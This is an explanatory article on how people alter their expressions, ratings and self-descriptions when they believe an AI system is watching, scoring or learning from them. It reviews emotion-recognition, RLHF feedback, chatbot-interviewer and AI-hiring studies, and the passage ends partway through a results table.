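# How people perform for AI systems that watch or learn from them, and what this does to feedback

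## What performing for an AI system means, and why feedback depends on it

People perform for an AI system when they change what they express because of who they believe is observing or what they believe the observer will do with what it records. This matters because many AI systems learn from human reactions. Music services count skipped songs, chat assistants collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and emotion recognition software infers emotional states from faces, voices, bodies or text. Developers usually treat these reactions as sincere reports of what people like or feel. But people often manage their expressions in front of one another, and they may well do the same once they know that a machine is watching, scoring or learning from them.

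### A smile in a driving simulator

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, asked five experienced drivers to explore a simulated maze for about eleven minutes each while a webcam filmed their faces. Software scored each frame for smiling. The researchers trained a neural network to predict that score from the view ahead of the car, then used the predictions to help steer a self-driving agent, so that it favoured directions in which a person would probably have smiled. The agent drove for about 80 seconds on average before a collision, compared with 53 seconds without the smile signal.

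So a smile can be a useful training signal, but it is harder to say what it signals, because what the driver feels, what the driver's face shows and what the software infers can all differ. The smile detector agreed well with human coders on similar videos (a correlation of 0.85), but that agreement only measures how well the software reads faces. Zadok and colleagues claimed little about how well faces reflect feelings. They treated smiles as an outward indicator of situations that tend to go with positive feeling.

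Inferring an emotion from a face is unreliable. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence that particular faces go with particular emotions. They cite an analysis of 47 studies in which people made the expected face in only about 19% of emotional events. They also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners produced the smile that crinkles the eyes and supposedly marks real happiness. Contact with an audience predicted that smile better than how happy the fighters said they were. People's faces also match the textbook expression more reliably when they pose an emotion on request than when they feel it. Software that looks for textbook faces may therefore detect acted happiness more easily than real happiness.

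Nothing in the simulator rewarded a driver for smiling, but a real car could. Smart Eye (2025), which sells sensors for car interiors, says its products can cover mood and emotion, and suggests that a car could play the passengers' favourite song at the right moment. In 2026, Biometric Update's *Lip reading, emotion sensing, face biometrics vie for place* described a Ford patent application in which the car would raise its volume or slow its speech in response to a confused look. A driver who discovered this would have a reason to fake confusion when they wanted either change.

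That driver would be performing. A driver who smiles for the camera because they wrongly believe it scores moods is also performing, but one who doesn't know the camera exists is not. Performing doesn't have to involve deceit. Someone who loves the song and grins extra widely to make sure the system registers it is exaggerating a true preference. A person is performing if they would have reacted differently to the same thing had they believed something different about the observer. The judo smiles are ambiguous by this test. The fighters may have managed their faces for the crowd, or people may simply smile more when they are with others.

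### Impression management and emotional labour

Sociologists developed most of the vocabulary for this long before AI systems began watching people. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, first published in 1956, Erving Goffman described impression management, in which people control what others see in order to shape others' opinion of them. He distinguished the expressions a person gives, chiefly words, from those they give off, such as posture or tone of voice, which others read as signs of what the person is like.

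In one of Goffman's examples, a crofter's wife in a Shetland farming community served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland and listened politely while he said how much he liked them. She checked his praise against how fast he lifted his fork and how heartily he chewed. The check works only as long as the guest doesn't know about it. Goffman also describes islanders who enjoyed watching a neighbour walk up to a cottage and put on a sociable expression just before he reached the door. Some visitors realised they were being watched and put on the sociable face a long way from the house.

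Goffman thought this game of concealment and discovery could go on endlessly, but that the watcher usually keeps the advantage because people are better at spotting faked casualness than at faking it. That advantage may not carry over to software. The crofter's wife could switch to a new clue whenever she grew suspicious, but a fixed program keeps using the old one, so a trick that works on it once will probably work again.

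In *The Managed Heart* (1983), Arlie Hochschild examined work in which employers require people to make a particular impression. She studied flight attendants at Delta Airlines, where a pilot told trainees that their smile was their "biggest asset" and that they should "really lay it on". She used the term emotional labour for managing one's feelings, or their display, because a job requires it.

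Attendants did this in two ways. In surface acting, they showed an emotion they did not feel. A veteran of United Airlines recalled learning to say "I know just how you feel" to passengers whatever had gone wrong, from lost luggage to a missing steak. In deep acting, they tried to feel the emotion they had to show. Delta's trainers asked them to think of the cabin as their own living room and the passenger as a personal guest. One recent graduate described seeing her sister's eyes in a stranger's face, which made her want to help. When passengers turned nasty, the trainers suggested thinking of them as children. Hochschild borrowed the idea of deep acting from the Russian director Constantin Stanislavski, who wanted actors to call up real feelings from memory instead of imitating their outward signs.

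This difference matters for emotion recognition. A better detector might catch surface acting, but even a perfect one couldn't catch deep acting. The attendant really does feel warm towards the passenger, so the reading is correct, even though the warmth comes from a training course. Measuring signals other than facial expressions may not help either. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes training a robot with feedback decoded from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. People can't fake brain activity the way they fake a smile, but someone who has talked themselves into a feeling presumably has the brain activity to match.

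Workers now perform emotional labour for software as well as for people. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers for *Emotion AI at Work* and found that people may manage their emotions for monitoring systems both to comply with their employer and to keep their real feelings private.

### Why people do it

Four motives account for most of the performing that researchers have looked for around AI systems:

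- Sparing the asker. The Shetland guest praised the food because the cook was standing there. Someone who rates a chatbot at the chatbot's own request might be kind for the same reason. This is one part of what survey researchers call social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good or that spare the asker.
- Winning a good assessment. Inspectors for an airline guide tested Delta's attendants by being deliberately demanding, and found them as bright as ever at the farewell. People under assessment put their effort where the assessor can look. Goffman noted that when customers judge a service on speed and quality, quality tends to slip first, because poor quality is easier to hide than slowness.
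- Steering what the system does next. A survey of Netflix and TikTok users in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) counted people as doing this if they gave a thumbs-up in order to get more of the same, or scrolled past unwanted videos faster than they otherwise would.
- Teaching the system. Here the person wants the system to get better at something and shapes reactions as a lesson. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people trained a software agent with key presses, and one group also used happy and sad faces as reward and punishment.

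There is no sharp line between steering and teaching. Roughly, people steer to get better results for themselves, but would make the effort to teach even if someone else benefited instead.

Experimenters can separate the motives because each should weaken under different conditions. People should be less courteous when they give their rating to a third party instead of to the thing they are rating. They should make less effort to impress an assessor when the score has no consequences, and they have reason to steer a system only if they believe it will adapt to them. Separating the motives is much harder outside the laboratory, because a single thumbs-up can serve all four at once.

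Performing doesn't have to be deliberate. Goffman allowed for people who calculate without quite noticing it, and for people whose role or tradition produces a well-designed impression that they never intended. People can also keep performing out of habit after their audience has gone. A first-year flight attendant at World Airways told Hochschild that after a long trip she giggled and chattered and could not shake off the elation she had worked up on board. If a dashboard camera had filmed her driving home, the recording would have looked the same as if she were acting cheerful for the camera. But she would not have been performing for it, because her cheer did not come from any belief about the camera.

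When people perform for an AI system because they were told to, it is also easy to mistake this for a strategy they chose. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, the experimenters told one group of trainers to use their facial expressions as reward, and expected livelier expressions from that group because its members would be posing. Lively expressions in such an experiment show that people can follow the instruction, but they are weak evidence that people would choose to teach with their faces without it.

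### From reactions to a reward model

Developers sort reactions into explicit feedback, which a person gives as a judgement (a rating, a correction, a choice between two answers), and implicit feedback, which is behaviour that somebody else reads as a judgement (a click, a skip, the time spent on a page). Explicit feedback is scarce. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, much of it as terse as "wrong". This makes implicit feedback attractive, but it doesn't easily replace explicit feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted users' reactions from chat logs and found that these improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

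The distinction lines up fairly well with Goffman's. A star rating is an expression given, while a skipped song is an expression given off. Like the guest's chewing, the skip is informative partly because the person isn't thinking of it as a message. Once listeners learn that skips count, they can skip songs to send a message.

The standard way to train language models on such reactions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect preference data, typically records of which of two answers to a prompt a person chose. They train a reward model on these records to predict how highly people would rate any given answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that preference data are not ground truth, since people judge under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident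 answer that is wrong.

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, and only the difference between the two scores matters.

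Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. If everyone chooses honestly, the score gap that fits their choices is about 0.41, because 1/(1 + exp(−0.41)) is about 0.60. Now suppose ten of the 40 who prefer B pick A because it has a friendlier tone and turning it down feels rude. The split becomes 70 to 30, and the gap roughly doubles to 0.85, though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. The language model will get that much more reward for sounding friendly.

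When raters compare two answers, performing distorts the reward model if it favours one answer over the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A rater who is equally generous to both answers therefore does not distort the comparison, although the same generosity would inflate an average of star ratings.

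### The exogeneity assumption

Learning from reactions in this way usually relies on the exogeneity assumption, which is that a person's reaction depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that will use the reaction. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, by Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, examines what happens when this assumption fails, modeling a platform and a user as players in a repeated game. The platform commits to a way of choosing what to show, and the user, knowing this, decides how to respond. A naive user reacts to each item as though it were the last, while a strategic user also considers how a click will affect what the platform shows later.

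Their example is a Facebook user who finds a post interesting but doesn't click on it, because they fear one click will bring a flood of similar posts. The data then wrongly suggest that the user isn't interested. For a while this may hurt nobody. The user gets a tolerable feed, and Cen and colleagues show that strategic behaviour can even raise the platform's own payoff, provided the algorithm stays the same and the user and platform want similar enough things.

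These records can mislead the company when it changes the algorithm. Suppose the new one no longer overreacts to single clicks. From the old records, the company would expect this user to ignore such posts, but the user no longer has a reason to ignore them and starts clicking. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform's estimate of how a new algorithm will perform can be arbitrarily bad if strategic users supplied the data. They also show that fitting a richer family of models to such data can leave the platform worse off. Switching to a signal that users don't yet control may help only briefly. If Facebook stops relying on likes and starts timing how long people linger on a post, users who hear about it can change how they scroll, much as the Shetland visitors learned to put on their smiles further from the house.

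Experiments, including some with music listeners, provide evidence that real users of recommenders behave this way. But the exogeneity assumption is different from sincerity, and performing can break either one without the other. If a rater praises every friendly answer out of courtesy, and would do so whatever algorithm used the ratings, the assumption holds even though the ratings don't reflect what the rater thinks. Someone who frowns extra hard at a bad answer so that the system will learn breaks the assumption while conveying an honest opinion.

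## Rating a computer to its face and confiding in a virtual interviewer

People can perform for a machine only if they see it, or somebody they imagine behind it, as an audience. Two lines of experiments bear on whether they do, and the results seem to conflict. In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford reported that people flattered a computer that asked for their opinion of it, much as they would a person. In 2014, researchers in Los Angeles reported that people tried less to make a good impression on an on-screen interviewer when they believed it was only a computer.

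### A tutor that asks for its own marks

Reeves and Nass (1996) explained the flattery with an example. If either of them phoned a reader to ask about the book they had written, the reader would probably be polite and say it was fine. If someone else called with the same question, the reader might give a less positive answer. Reeves and Nass held that people treat computers the same way, rating a computer more kindly when it asks about its own performance.

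Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested this in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants worked with a computer and then judged its performance. In each experiment, ten people answered on that computer, ten on an identical computer elsewhere, and ten on paper. The computer communicated by text in one experiment and by voice in the other. In both, people were more positive when they answered on the computer they were judging. Their answers also varied less from person to person. The researchers took this as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions should differ more than polite ones.

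The procedure made the polite answer obvious. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. Participants believed that it was choosing facts to suit what they already knew, but everyone saw the same 20. It then gave them a 12-question test, told everyone that they had got eight right, and displayed praise for its own teaching as it went through the answers. At the end, participants rated how well adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm" described the session. The computer otherwise gave them little reason to be polite. It used only text, with no face or voice, and referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I".

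Nass and his colleagues explained the result with a theory called "computers are social actors". Human brains evolved in a world where only living things talked, taught and gave praise. According to the theory, these cues therefore set off social habits automatically, even in people who know that a computer has no feelings. Participants in these experiments denied having been polite, which is consistent with an automatic habit but also with the possibility that they weren't polite. Under the theory, these habits should persist even as people get used to computers, because evolution is slow.

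An experiment with only ten people per group can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Psychologists call this measure d, and consider 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The politeness effects ranged from 1.07 to 2.06. When a small experiment finds a statistically significant effect, the estimate tends to be too high, because a lower one would not have reached significance.

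### Repeating the experiment

Later, larger experiments mostly found weaker effects. When 108 people rated a smartphone they had just used, their ratings were almost the same whether they answered on that phone or on another one the experimenters supplied (d = 0.015). They gave harsher ratings when they answered on their own phones. In another experiment, 63 people rated a life-sized virtual character called Max. They rated him more competent when he asked the questions himself than when they filled in a questionnaire in the same room, but no friendlier.

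People would presumably be more polite to a robot with a body and a voice than to a desktop computer. At the Bundeswehr University Munich, 107 students chatted for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours and said it planned to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink. The students then rated aloud how likeable Pepper was and how well the conversation had gone. A third of them gave their ratings to Pepper itself, a third to another humanoid robot, Nao, and the rest to a tablet computer. The experimenters took Pepper out of the room before the Nao and tablet groups gave their ratings.

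On a five-point scale, Pepper's likeability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when Nao asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. The averages for the quality of the conversation were 4.16, 4.13 and 4.36. None of the differences the experimenters tested was statistically significant. Both averages were highest when the tablet asked, even though participants should have been bluntest with it.

This makes an effect as large as the original one unlikely, but a moderate one could still exist. For likeability, the data are compatible with students rating Pepper up to 0.41 standard deviations higher when Pepper itself asked than when the tablet did, and up to 0.88 higher than when Nao did. The chat was also short and pleasant, so students may have had few criticisms to soften. They said they had thought, to a moderate degree, about "the human behind the machine" (3.30 out of 5). If they were sparing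 the researchers' feelings, their ratings wouldn't depend on which device asked the questions.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original procedure with the same facts, fake test and self-praise. Of 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, 74 rated the computer on that computer and 58 on an identical one in the next room. Both groups gave it an average of 5.7. In the original study, the averages were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The replication also found no sign that answers were more uniform on the same computer. Its sample was large enough to rule out a politeness effect much bigger than a third of a standard deviation.

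The result doesn't show that the Dutch students were being honest. Heyselaar points out that people now tend to assume all computers are connected, so the students may have been polite on both machines. This fits the scores, since both groups rated the computer about as highly as the Stanford students had to its face. But the Dutch students may simply have liked the tutor more than the Stanford students did. Ratings on paper might have helped distinguish between these explanations, but Heyselaar left that condition out because people may answer differently on paper for other reasons.

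Heyselaar favors novelty as the explanation. The original participants used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and gave compliments was new to them. On this view, people treat a technology socially only while it is new, and will stop treating today's chatbots that way within a generation. One replication with one old technology can't establish that. The "no longer" in the title also implies that the theory once applied, but the original result may have been due to chance in a small sample.

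Researchers who work with newer machines disagree about whether the theory still holds. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that it should hold for chatbots built on language models, because they are new and give far richer social cues than a desktop computer. *One size fits all?* reports that people did not extend the same consideration to robots as to other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 chatbot experiment, found that a chatbot that wrote in a conversational, human tone still gave people more of a sense that someone was there, but the effects were generally smaller than before.

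### Chatbots that ask for ratings

The direct way to update the Stanford experiment would be to have a language-model chatbot ask some people what they think of it, and to give others the same questions on a plain form. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, came close. An AI interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice or by text, and those who finished rated the experience at least as highly as they rated a standard survey. But they gave these ratings on an ordinary survey form, much like the Stanford participants who rated the first computer on a different one. They might have given higher ratings if the AI interviewer had asked for them.

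Chatbots that collect opinions about something other than themselves do seem to get friendlier answers. According to Rotterdam School of Management's *New research reveals online retailers can use chatbots to manipulate*, consumers who submitted reviews through a chatbot gave higher ratings and less detail. The researchers saw this in online film reviews and in a field experiment with course evaluations. *The Rise of Robo-Reviews*, an earlier paper by Goeken, Tsekouras and colleagues from the same team, attributes the higher ratings to audience tuning, in which people shift what they say towards what they think the listener would like to hear. The effect was stronger when the product or service was objectively poor. This is consistent with tact, since someone who enjoyed the film has nothing to hide. But people also enjoyed talking to the chatbots, especially the humanlike ones, and a good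 mood can raise a rating even when the reviewer isn't being tactful.

*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 25 students used more polite language with ChatGPT when they spoke than when they typed, and also attributed more consciousness to it. In another experiment, with 1,684 people, users became less polite over the course of a session. That decline fits Heyselaar's idea that the social habit wears off, although people also use fewer pleasantries with colleagues as a conversation goes on. Saying "please" doesn't make feedback less accurate. Someone can thank a chatbot warmly and then give it a thumbs-down, so polite wording doesn't establish that people also rate its answers generously.

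### An interviewer with or without a person behind it

People in a health interview have their own image to protect, whereas people rating a tutor are sparing someone else's feelings. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether people protect their image less when talking to a machine. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist to talk to SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen. The character first asked general questions ("Where are you from originally?"), then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with happier topics. It also nodded, smiled and offered sympathy.

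The experimenters told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the others that it was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose its lines. In both groups, a hidden person operated the character in some sessions and software ran it in the rest. This 2×2 design separates the effect of believing that a person is operating the character from the effect of a person actually doing so. Every participant sat alone in the room.

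Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured how much they had feared that the interviewer would think badly of them. Another measured impression management by how strongly they agreed with flattering statements about themselves, such as "I never regret my decisions". A high score suggests that someone is trying to make themselves look good.

| Average score | Believed it was a computer | Believed a person was operating it | p-value |
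|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | .03 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | .05 |
| Rating of the system's usability | 72.46 | 68.54 | .075 |

People who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid and tried less to make a good impression. Whether a person or a computer actually operated the character made no detectable difference to either score. The researchers concluded that the "mere belief" that another person is observing is enough to make people more guarded.

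The effect is modest. For impression management, d was 0.37, which means that a randomly chosen person who believed in a human operator would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time. The evidence is also borderline. The test statistic was 3.88, and with that many participants it needed to reach about 3.91 to pass the usual significance threshold, so the printed p-value of .05 was rounded down slightly. For fear, the researchers report a d of 0.75, but the value calculated from their test statistic is about 0.39.

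The researchers cut the sample from 239 people to 154. They dropped 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed, and everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked afterwards whether a computer or a human had controlled the character, which by subtraction was 64 people. The tests cover slightly fewer than 154, partly because the software failed in nine sessions. Dropping people for what they believed undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. If suspicious people refused to accept that nobody was listening, they would have been dropped from the computer group but kept in the other one, making the computer group look more relaxed than it should.

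Participants who believed that a colleague was choosing the character's lines rated the system's usability slightly lower than other participants did, though this difference could easily be chance. Politeness to a person behind the machine should have raised their ratings. Gratch and colleagues suggest that people who felt safe may have credited the system for that feeling. Participants did notice quality, giving the system higher scores when a person was secretly running it (73.85 against 67.16), probably because the software made more mistakes.

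None of these scores measures what people told the interviewer. A companion paper led by Lucas partly filled this gap by examining displayed sadness, which was more intense in people who believed they were talking to a computer. USC Today, the university's news site, reported that these people were also more honest about their symptoms, however embarrassing. Remarks that participants volunteered in the original experiment support this. One who had heard about the colleague in the next room complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Another, in the computer group, had shared personal things because "a human being would be judgmental".

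Earlier work had found something similar without an animated character. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) presented an interviewer as human to some people and as a computer to others, and found that people made more effort to engage, appease or defer to the interviewer when it was described as human. Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* also found that people behave differently with a computer than with a person, contrary to the view that the two kinds of conversation are similar.

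### AI interviewers since 2025

Survey researchers have long known that people admit more on a form they fill in alone than to an interviewer, for instance about drugs, drinking or sexual partners. An AI interviewer could resemble either, because nobody is present but the questions arrive in conversation. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, notes that a more conversational chatbot got people to reveal more about themselves but slightly increased social desirability bias. This finding comes from an experiment by Rhim and colleagues that compared a plain survey chatbot with a humanised one. People also spent longer with the humanised version and liked it more, according to the summary in *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*.

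So people can open up and polish their image at the same time, and a long, personal answer is not necessarily candid. Most recent studies of AI interviewers don't measure candour. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or an AI about times they had needed help with their studies. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. Nearly all answers were on topic in both groups, and the researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, though with only 41 people they could have missed a sizeable one.

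The students knew which kind of interviewer they had, and Guven and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how much they disclosed. Only students with the AI interviewer pressed the skip button, 22 times in total. They may have felt less need to be polite to a machine, or they may have been tired of its questions.

Ohio State Democracy Institute's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes a larger experiment, with 2,243 US adults, in which an AI that could ask up to three follow-up questions also drew out more information. The experiment didn't test candour either. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) comes closer to doing so. After phone surveys that touched on personal finances, crime and violence, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing these topics with an AI as with a human. But this comfort was self-reported, and people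 can feel comfortable without telling the truth.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, describe a web survey of 1,800 people in which chatbots categorized some open-ended answers on the spot and asked respondents to confirm the result. Respondents tended to say yes, even to some categories that didn't fit, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence bias. They may have been being polite to the chatbot or trying to finish the survey quickly, but the error in the data is the same either way.

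Barari and colleagues explain that an earlier laboratory comparison of human and AI interviewers couldn't settle whether people are more candid with a chatbot about sensitive topics, because student monitors oversaw the conversations. People are unlikely to feel alone with a machine when a fellow student is watching.

### The person behind the machine

Both lines of work could be right, because they varied different things. In the politeness experiments, the researchers changed which machine asked the question, but the same experimenters would read the answers in every group. The virtual interviewer experiment kept the machine the same and changed whether a person seemed to be watching. If people mostly perform for other people, moving the questionnaire to another computer should have little effect, and mentioning a colleague in the next room should have more. The results roughly fit this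 pattern if we give the tiny early experiments less weight than the later ones.

How candid people are also seems to depend on when someone will learn their answer. Gratch and colleagues cite a survey method in which the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet placed in a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will open the envelope later. Apparently, someone who will read the answer later inhibits them less than someone who is reacting now. That would help an AI interviewer get candid answers even when its users know that researchers will study the transcript.

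Participants in *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), a study of an AI co-host for video meetings, drew this distinction themselves. One expected to give the co-host a "very honest answer" about how a meeting was going because it was "an inanimate being". Another did not want the co-host to notify the human host without checking first.

The stakes are higher in military health screening, where soldiers may worry about who will see that they reported symptoms of trauma. Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes research by Lucas and colleagues that compared the official post-deployment health assessments of 29 active-duty service members with an anonymous version. The researchers also used a virtual interviewer, and credited it with helping people disclose because they perceived less stigma. The anonymous version eases the worry about who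 will see the answers without adding a machine, so it helps distinguish relief at being anonymous from trust in the virtual interviewer.

Expecting a human to read the answers can't fully explain these results, however. A film review has human readers whether a chatbot or a form collects it, yet the chatbot collected higher ratings. People also gave more socially desirable answers to Rhim's humanised chatbot than to the plain one. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which social desirability bias grew over time among patients who kept talking to a virtual character and shrank among those who used a text-based system. This also counts against the novelty explanation, since it suggests that people can come to care more about what a character "thinks" as they get to know it.

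People don't always reveal more to a machine. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 people told a chatbot more when they believed it was a person. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that an AI could create more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. These findings are compatible with the virtual interviewer experiment if people open up more to a person when they want to be understood, but more to a machine when they fear embarrassment, as they might when describing a symptom.

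A better test would separately vary who asks the question and who reads the answer. Either a chatbot or a plain form would ask for the same rating or confession, and the experimenters would tell people either that the chatbot's developers would read every answer or that nobody would. The promise of privacy should make people franker with both the chatbot and the form if what matters is who reads the answers. If people treat the chatbot itself as an audience, they should still rate it more kindly when it asks than when the form does, even if they believe no human will read their answers.

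The machines in these experiments also had no power over anyone. The tutor couldn't lower a grade and SimSensei couldn't refuse treatment, so people had little reason to impress the machines themselves. They have more reason to impress an AI that helps decide who gets a job.

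## Job applicants who know an AI will assess them

Job applicants who want to impress an AI assessor have to guess which qualities it will rate highly. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies of how people guess, with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI rather than a person to assess them, which the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

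### Describing oneself to an algorithm

In most of the studies, the researchers told a random half of the participants that an AI would assess them and the other half that a person would, then asked everyone to describe themselves. In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. The researchers kept the task secret so that it wouldn't hint at a right approach. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale from 1 to 7, five of them analytical ("I would figure things out logically") and five intuitive ("I would go by what felt good to me"). People who expected an AI agreed more with the analytical statements, averaging 6.00 against 5.59 for those who expected a person, and less with the intuitive ones, averaging 4.20 against 4.82.

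People can agree with every flattering statement on a scale like this, so in later studies participants had to rank four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The researchers added up the positions of the four analytical attributes, which gives a total between 10, with all four at the top, and 26, with all four at the bottom. In Study 4 the median was 16 for people who expected an algorithm and 18 for those who expected a person, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

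| Study | Participants | What they were applying for | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 | A real freelance job | d = 0.25 |
| Study 1 | 513 | An imagined college place | d = 0.44 |
| Four replications of Study 1 | 1,424 | Imagined college places and jobs | d = 0.22 to 0.72 |
| Study 2 | 1,166 | An imagined job | d = 0.30 |
| Study 3 | 1,138 | An imagined position | d = 0.26 |
| Study 4 | 1,789 | A real research pool | r = 0.11 |
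| Study 5a | 2,321 | A real research pool | r = 0.10 |
| Study 5b | 2,370 | A real research pool | r = 0.06 |
| Study 6 | 2,330 | A real research pool | r = 0.15 |

The ranking studies measure effect size with r. An r of 0.10 means that a randomly chosen person from the AI group would look more analytical than one from the other group about 56% of the time. These effects are small but very consistent.

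Only the pilot involved people seeking an actual job. The researchers posted two versions of an advertisement for an event planner on the freelancing site Upwork, one saying that an AI would assess applications and the other that a human would. Freelancers rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment. They also asked freelancers to describe themselves "to convince" their assessor, which encourages people to perform. In Studies 4 to 6, members of Prolific, a website for paid research studies, applied to join an exclusive pool of research participants. Their answers had real consequences, but much less serious ones than in a job application.

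The researchers also surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played assessment games made by the company Equalture, which hadn't told them whether a human or an algorithm was assessing them. Applicants who more strongly suspected an algorithm also reported adjusting their behavior more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation in reported adjustment.

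### Testing the belief about AI

Goergen and colleagues think people emphasize analysis because they believe AI values it. In Study 1, participants rated how much they thought their assessor valued analytical attributes over intuitive ones. The average was 5.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.19 for the human (d = 1.23). This gap was much larger than the 0.41-point difference in analytical self-descriptions, and the belief could statistically account for about 0.30 points of that difference. A correlation can't establish that the belief came first, so the researchers also tried to change the belief.

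In Study 5a, some of the people who expected an algorithm first had to write why they might be wrong about what it was good at. Their median ranking score was 20, compared with 18 for others who expected an algorithm and 20 for people who expected a human. In Study 5b, participants read that it was a "misjudgment" to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition, and wrote a reason the algorithm might focus on those qualities. They presented themselves as more intuitive than people who expected a human (21 against 20).

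This is good evidence that the belief matters, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. In a pretest, the exercise from Study 5a closed only about half of the gap in beliefs about the two assessors, yet in the main study it closed the entire gap in self-presentation. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The exercise also required writing, which put people off. In the main study, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to write, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups, and those who stayed may have been unusually cooperative.

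Study 6 tested a common arrangement in which AI handles the early stages of hiring and a human makes the final decision. The median was 19, between 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone. Applicants seem to adjust to the whole process as they understand it.

### Where the 27% comes from

In Study 3, people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. The first time, some of them had no assessor. This group averaged 5.42 on the analytical statements, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. So people also perform for human assessors, but in this case less than half as much as for an AI.

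About 390 people faced one assessment by an AI and one by a human. Their analytical scores averaged 6.00 under AI assessment and 5.52 under human assessment. The researchers calculated that if an employer accepted anyone scoring above 6, 27% of participants would be selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

No employer selected anyone, and the researchers chose the cut-off themselves. It is so close to the average scores that even a small shift moves many people across it, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns. People's answers also vary from day to day, so some would have crossed the cut-off even with the same assessor both times. The 27% includes these people, and it doesn't subtract those who would have been selected only by a human. An employer with a fixed number of places would take the highest scorers instead of everyone above a cut-off, so if all the applicants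 raised their scores by half a point, the same people would get in.

### Doing the work differently

Applicants who call themselves analytical have changed only how they describe themselves. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) examined whether people also work differently for an AI. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told 103 people that a graduate would grade the captions and the other 105 that ChatGPT would. Captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and each one that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. People therefore gained nothing from a lenient grader, because leniency would help their competitors just as much.

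ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption out of 9, whichever grader the writer had expected.

| Average | Writer expected a human | Writer expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Writing time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

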